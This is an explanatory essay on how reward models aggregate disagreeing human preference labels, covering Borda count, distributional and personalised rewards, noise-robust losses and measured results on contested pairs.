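In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to labels with hidden context ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against all the alternatives. Borda count is an old voting rule, so training a reward model on pooled labels combines annotators' preferences the way an election under that rule would.

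The proof is short. At the best fit, every answer y satisfies

average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

where z runs over the candidate answers. The left side is the win rate the model predicts and the right side is the actual one. Raising r(y) always raises the left side, so an answer with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

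Borda count can rank answers differently from a majority vote. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

A majority prefers A to B and A to C, but B gets the highest score. The fitted Bradley–Terry model gives B a 63% chance of beating A, although only 45% of annotators would choose B over A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to pick an answer that wins every head-to-head vote as a known defect of Borda count.

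But it's debatable whether A should win, because 45% of annotators rank it last and none rank B last. Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, which critics say rewards blandness.

Two routine decisions by the developer can change the winner. The first is whether to replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before training. If the developer does, A wins two contests and B wins one, so A gets the highest score. Halpern and colleagues identify this as another voting rule, Copeland's. The second is how to sample answers for comparison. B's advantage comes entirely from beating C, and it disappears if C makes up less than a tenth of the sampled answers. A language model that writes many paraphrases of C therefore helps B, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many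 near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels and lets every answer have its own score. Real reward models compute scores from shared parameters, which can cause worse failures. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a reward calculated as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank an answer below one that every annotator considers worse. The weights must fit all the comparisons at once, and the unanimous pair may have little influence on them. Attribute models are also weighted sums, so they can fail the same way.

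A reward model could avoid some of its loss if it knew every vote share. Dong and colleagues split this avoidable loss into a part caused by features that treat different answers as identical and a part caused by disagreements, such as voting cycles, that no set of scores can match. They prove that richer features shrink the first part and can enlarge the second, and in several experiments the total was lowest with features of intermediate detail. But richer features can't make the best possible fit worse, because a network can give two answers the same score even when it can tell them apart. If the total rises, the cause must be limited data or restrictions on the scores.

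### When averaging does harm

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that Borda count is harmless when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each answer independently. The model then ranks answers by their average value to people. Ordinary occasion noise may come close to this condition.

Differences in taste or need often don't average out. Shirali and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. A label records only which answer someone preferred, so a rich student's mild annoyance counts as much as a poor student's urgent need. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave the grants out, even though mentioning them would do more good on average. No training method can reliably avoid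 this, because of a limit on anonymous labels that they also proved.

Later training magnifies such errors. In the standard method, the trained model's probability of writing answer y is proportional to

(original probability of y) × e^(β r(y))

where β sets how hard the developer optimises. In the three-answer example, B leads A by about 0.53 points. If A and B start out equally likely, B becomes 1.7 times as likely as A with β = 1 and about 200 times as likely with β = 10. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats the limiting case, in which the model always gives the Borda winner, and proposes a rule that represents groups in proportion to their size. Another alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, skips the scores and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. In the example it would always choose A, which suits the 55% and gives everyone else their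 last choice.

### Contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues, who sorted disagreements into ten apparent causes, also tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement. They trained models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and evaluated them on 500 new pairs from each. One type of model predicted HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, combined across annotators. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a favourite, and by 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed favourite than to the gap for a tie.

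A clear lead on a contested pair can be correct. With four annotators, many contested pairs split 3–1, so a prediction of 75% would be about right. A more serious problem is that the size of the lead didn't help identify contested pairs. When the researchers used small leads as a sign of strong disagreement, every single-score model had an AUC below 0.5, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label didn't help. Pairs that annotators agreed were ties may explain part of this result if they were counted as uncontested, because they also produce small leads.

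The researchers then trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. In one version, each answer has a mean and a variance, and the model learns to reproduce the shares of annotators who called the pair a tie, a slight preference or a strong one. Wide distributions with similar means indicate a contested pair. On MultiPref, this version identified contested pairs with an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and accuracy was unchanged at 66%. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the full distribution of ratings reached an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for the best single-score model, but lost about two points of accuracy.

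Both improvements are about 0.16. With 500 test pairs, of which perhaps 55 to 75 were strongly contested, each AUC has a margin of error of 0.07 or 0.08, so the gains are probably real but their size is uncertain. An AUC of 0.65 is still low, and a developer who used a measure this weak to remove contested pairs would also remove many others.

On MultiPref, an LLM judge with a widely used prompt declared a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). Declaring winners in contested cases can penalise cautious models. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. In the 21 cases where some answers complied and others refused, the judge always preferred compliance. In the six cases where a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, that model lost five times.

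### Twenty-five labels per pair

Infinity-Chat, the dataset behind *Artificial Hivemind*, has 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of answers and 25 ratings for each of 750 single answers. All the prompts are open-ended, such as a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers compared people's average judgments with the scores of six reward models and four LLM judges. The correlations were lower for answers of similar quality and for answers people disagreed about, and the researchers concluded that models are poorly calibrated in these cases.

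But correlations fall whenever the range narrows, even if a model is equally good everywhere. Height predicts success in basketball fairly well across the whole population but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. The average correlation of the six reward models fell from 0.20 across all pairs to 0.09 in the 60% that people found most similar. If quality differences follow a bell curve and those 60% are the pairs with the smallest differences, their spread would be 46% of the original, and this narrowing alone would lower a correlation of 0.20 to 0.09.

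This match is partly luck, because the researchers chose pairs by how many people called them similar, which doesn't track the average difference exactly. They tried other ways of choosing similar answers instead of correcting for the narrower range, and described the results as consistent. For the single answers, however, the results depend on the method. The reward models' correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.18 when the researchers chose the most similar 60% from the whole dataset, but only to 0.31 when they chose similar answers within each prompt, which preserves the differences between prompts.

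The results for contested pairs have the same problem, since a pair that splits people evenly has an average difference near zero. For single answers, the outcome depended on how the researchers measured disagreement. Among the 30 most contested answers, the reward models' correlation was −0.07 by one measure. By another it was 0.38, higher than in the full dataset. With only 30 answers, either figure could be off by more than 0.3.

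Infinity-Chat could support a better test because it has 25 labels per pair. Researchers can compare the probability a reward model predicts for each answer with the share of people who chose it, then subtract the error expected from a sample of 25. A narrow range would not distort that comparison.

### Four treatments

Developers can respond to the residual in four main ways. Each is reasonable under one explanation and harmful under another, as a pair with a true 70–30 split shows:

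| Treatment | Assumed cause of the residual | What the model learns from a 70–30 pair | What is lost if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out contested pairs | Mistakes, or questions with no useful answer | 93–7, if only unanimous panels of three count | Minority tastes, and criteria that only some annotators notice |
| Noise-robust loss | Accidental swaps at a known rate | 83–17, for an assumed rate of 20% | Real disagreement, which becomes false confidence |
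| Distributional rewards | Differences between people or objectives | 70–30, with a wide spread | Distinctive answers, if the developer penalises spread |
| Personalisation | Stable taste | Nearly 100–0 for some users and 0–100 for others | Data, spent on fitting each person's accidents |

The 93% in the first row comes from selection. Three annotators all choose the favourite with probability 0.7³, or 34%, and all choose the other answer with probability 0.3³, or 3%. Discarding every split panel therefore leaves about 37% of such pairs, and annotators chose the favourite in 93% of those, although users still disagree about which answer is better.

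Filtering can still correct mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) kept a label if two reward models supported it and flipped it if they didn't. People who checked the results agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. With a single older reward model as the filter, they agreed with only 57% to 61% of the flips. Filtering also risks reversing labels that reflect a criterion the existing models haven't learned, which are the labels someone studying the residual would most want to keep.

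There is some evidence that aggregating annotators' labels makes models overconfident. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), classifiers trained on majority labels for hateful and offensive posts were too confident on the posts that divided annotators. The researchers suggest that reward models behave similarly but haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that a 2–1 split may only mean that one person misread the post.

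Noise-robust losses keep all the labels and try to undo the errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one for models trained directly on preference pairs:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) × loss(label as given) − ε × loss(label swapped) ] / (1 − 2ε)

This correction effectively replaces an observed share p with (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε). If accidents really swap 20% of labels, setting ε to 0.2 recovers the true share. But if a 70–30 split reflects differences in taste, the same setting turns it into 83–17, and setting ε to 0.3 makes it unanimous.

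The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates rates from very low to nearly 50% in public datasets, and argues that they vary by pair because ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. A single value of ε would then correct clear pairs too much and ambiguous ones too little. Tests of robust methods often don't reveal this problem. For example, in one experiment in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), researchers swapped the labels on pairs of handwritten digits at a uniform rate, which guaranteed that the assumption of a single error rate was true.

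Distributional rewards preserve the disagreement and leave the developer to decide how to handle it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested them on HH-RLHF, without marking whether each label concerned helpfulness or harmlessness. A standard model trained on both kinds of label scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The researchers also trained a distributional model and scored each answer by the low end of its distribution, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. The rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

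Caution was appropriate there because one side of the disagreement concerned safety. The same rule applied to poems or jokes would mark down anything that some people love and others hate. A wide distribution may also reflect occasion noise, which Siththaranjan and colleagues also count as hidden context, and in that case the developer would be penalising answers for being hard to judge.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) use several reward functions instead of one distribution. They train a small set so that, when annotators split 70–30 on a pair, functions with 70% of the total weight prefer the majority's choice. Their sets matched annotators' vote shares better than the best possible single deterministic reward, but that reward had to predict 100–0 on every pair. A Bradley–Terry model would have been a harder comparison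 because it can also predict 70–30 on a single pair.

Personalised reward models go furthest in treating the residual as taste. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a low-rank model that represents each person's preferences as a weighted sum of shared reward functions. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the model can represent someone who dislikes what others like only if one of the shared functions already captures that dislike.

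Personalising a single attribute has produced only small measured gains, and it risks mistaking noise for a preference. Someone who doesn't care about format and chooses between prose and lists 16 times has a 21% chance of picking one format at least 11 times. A model that treated such a split as a real preference would be wrong about roughly one in five indifferent users. Pulling each person's weights towards the average reduces these errors, but it also hides real tastes until that person supplies more labels.
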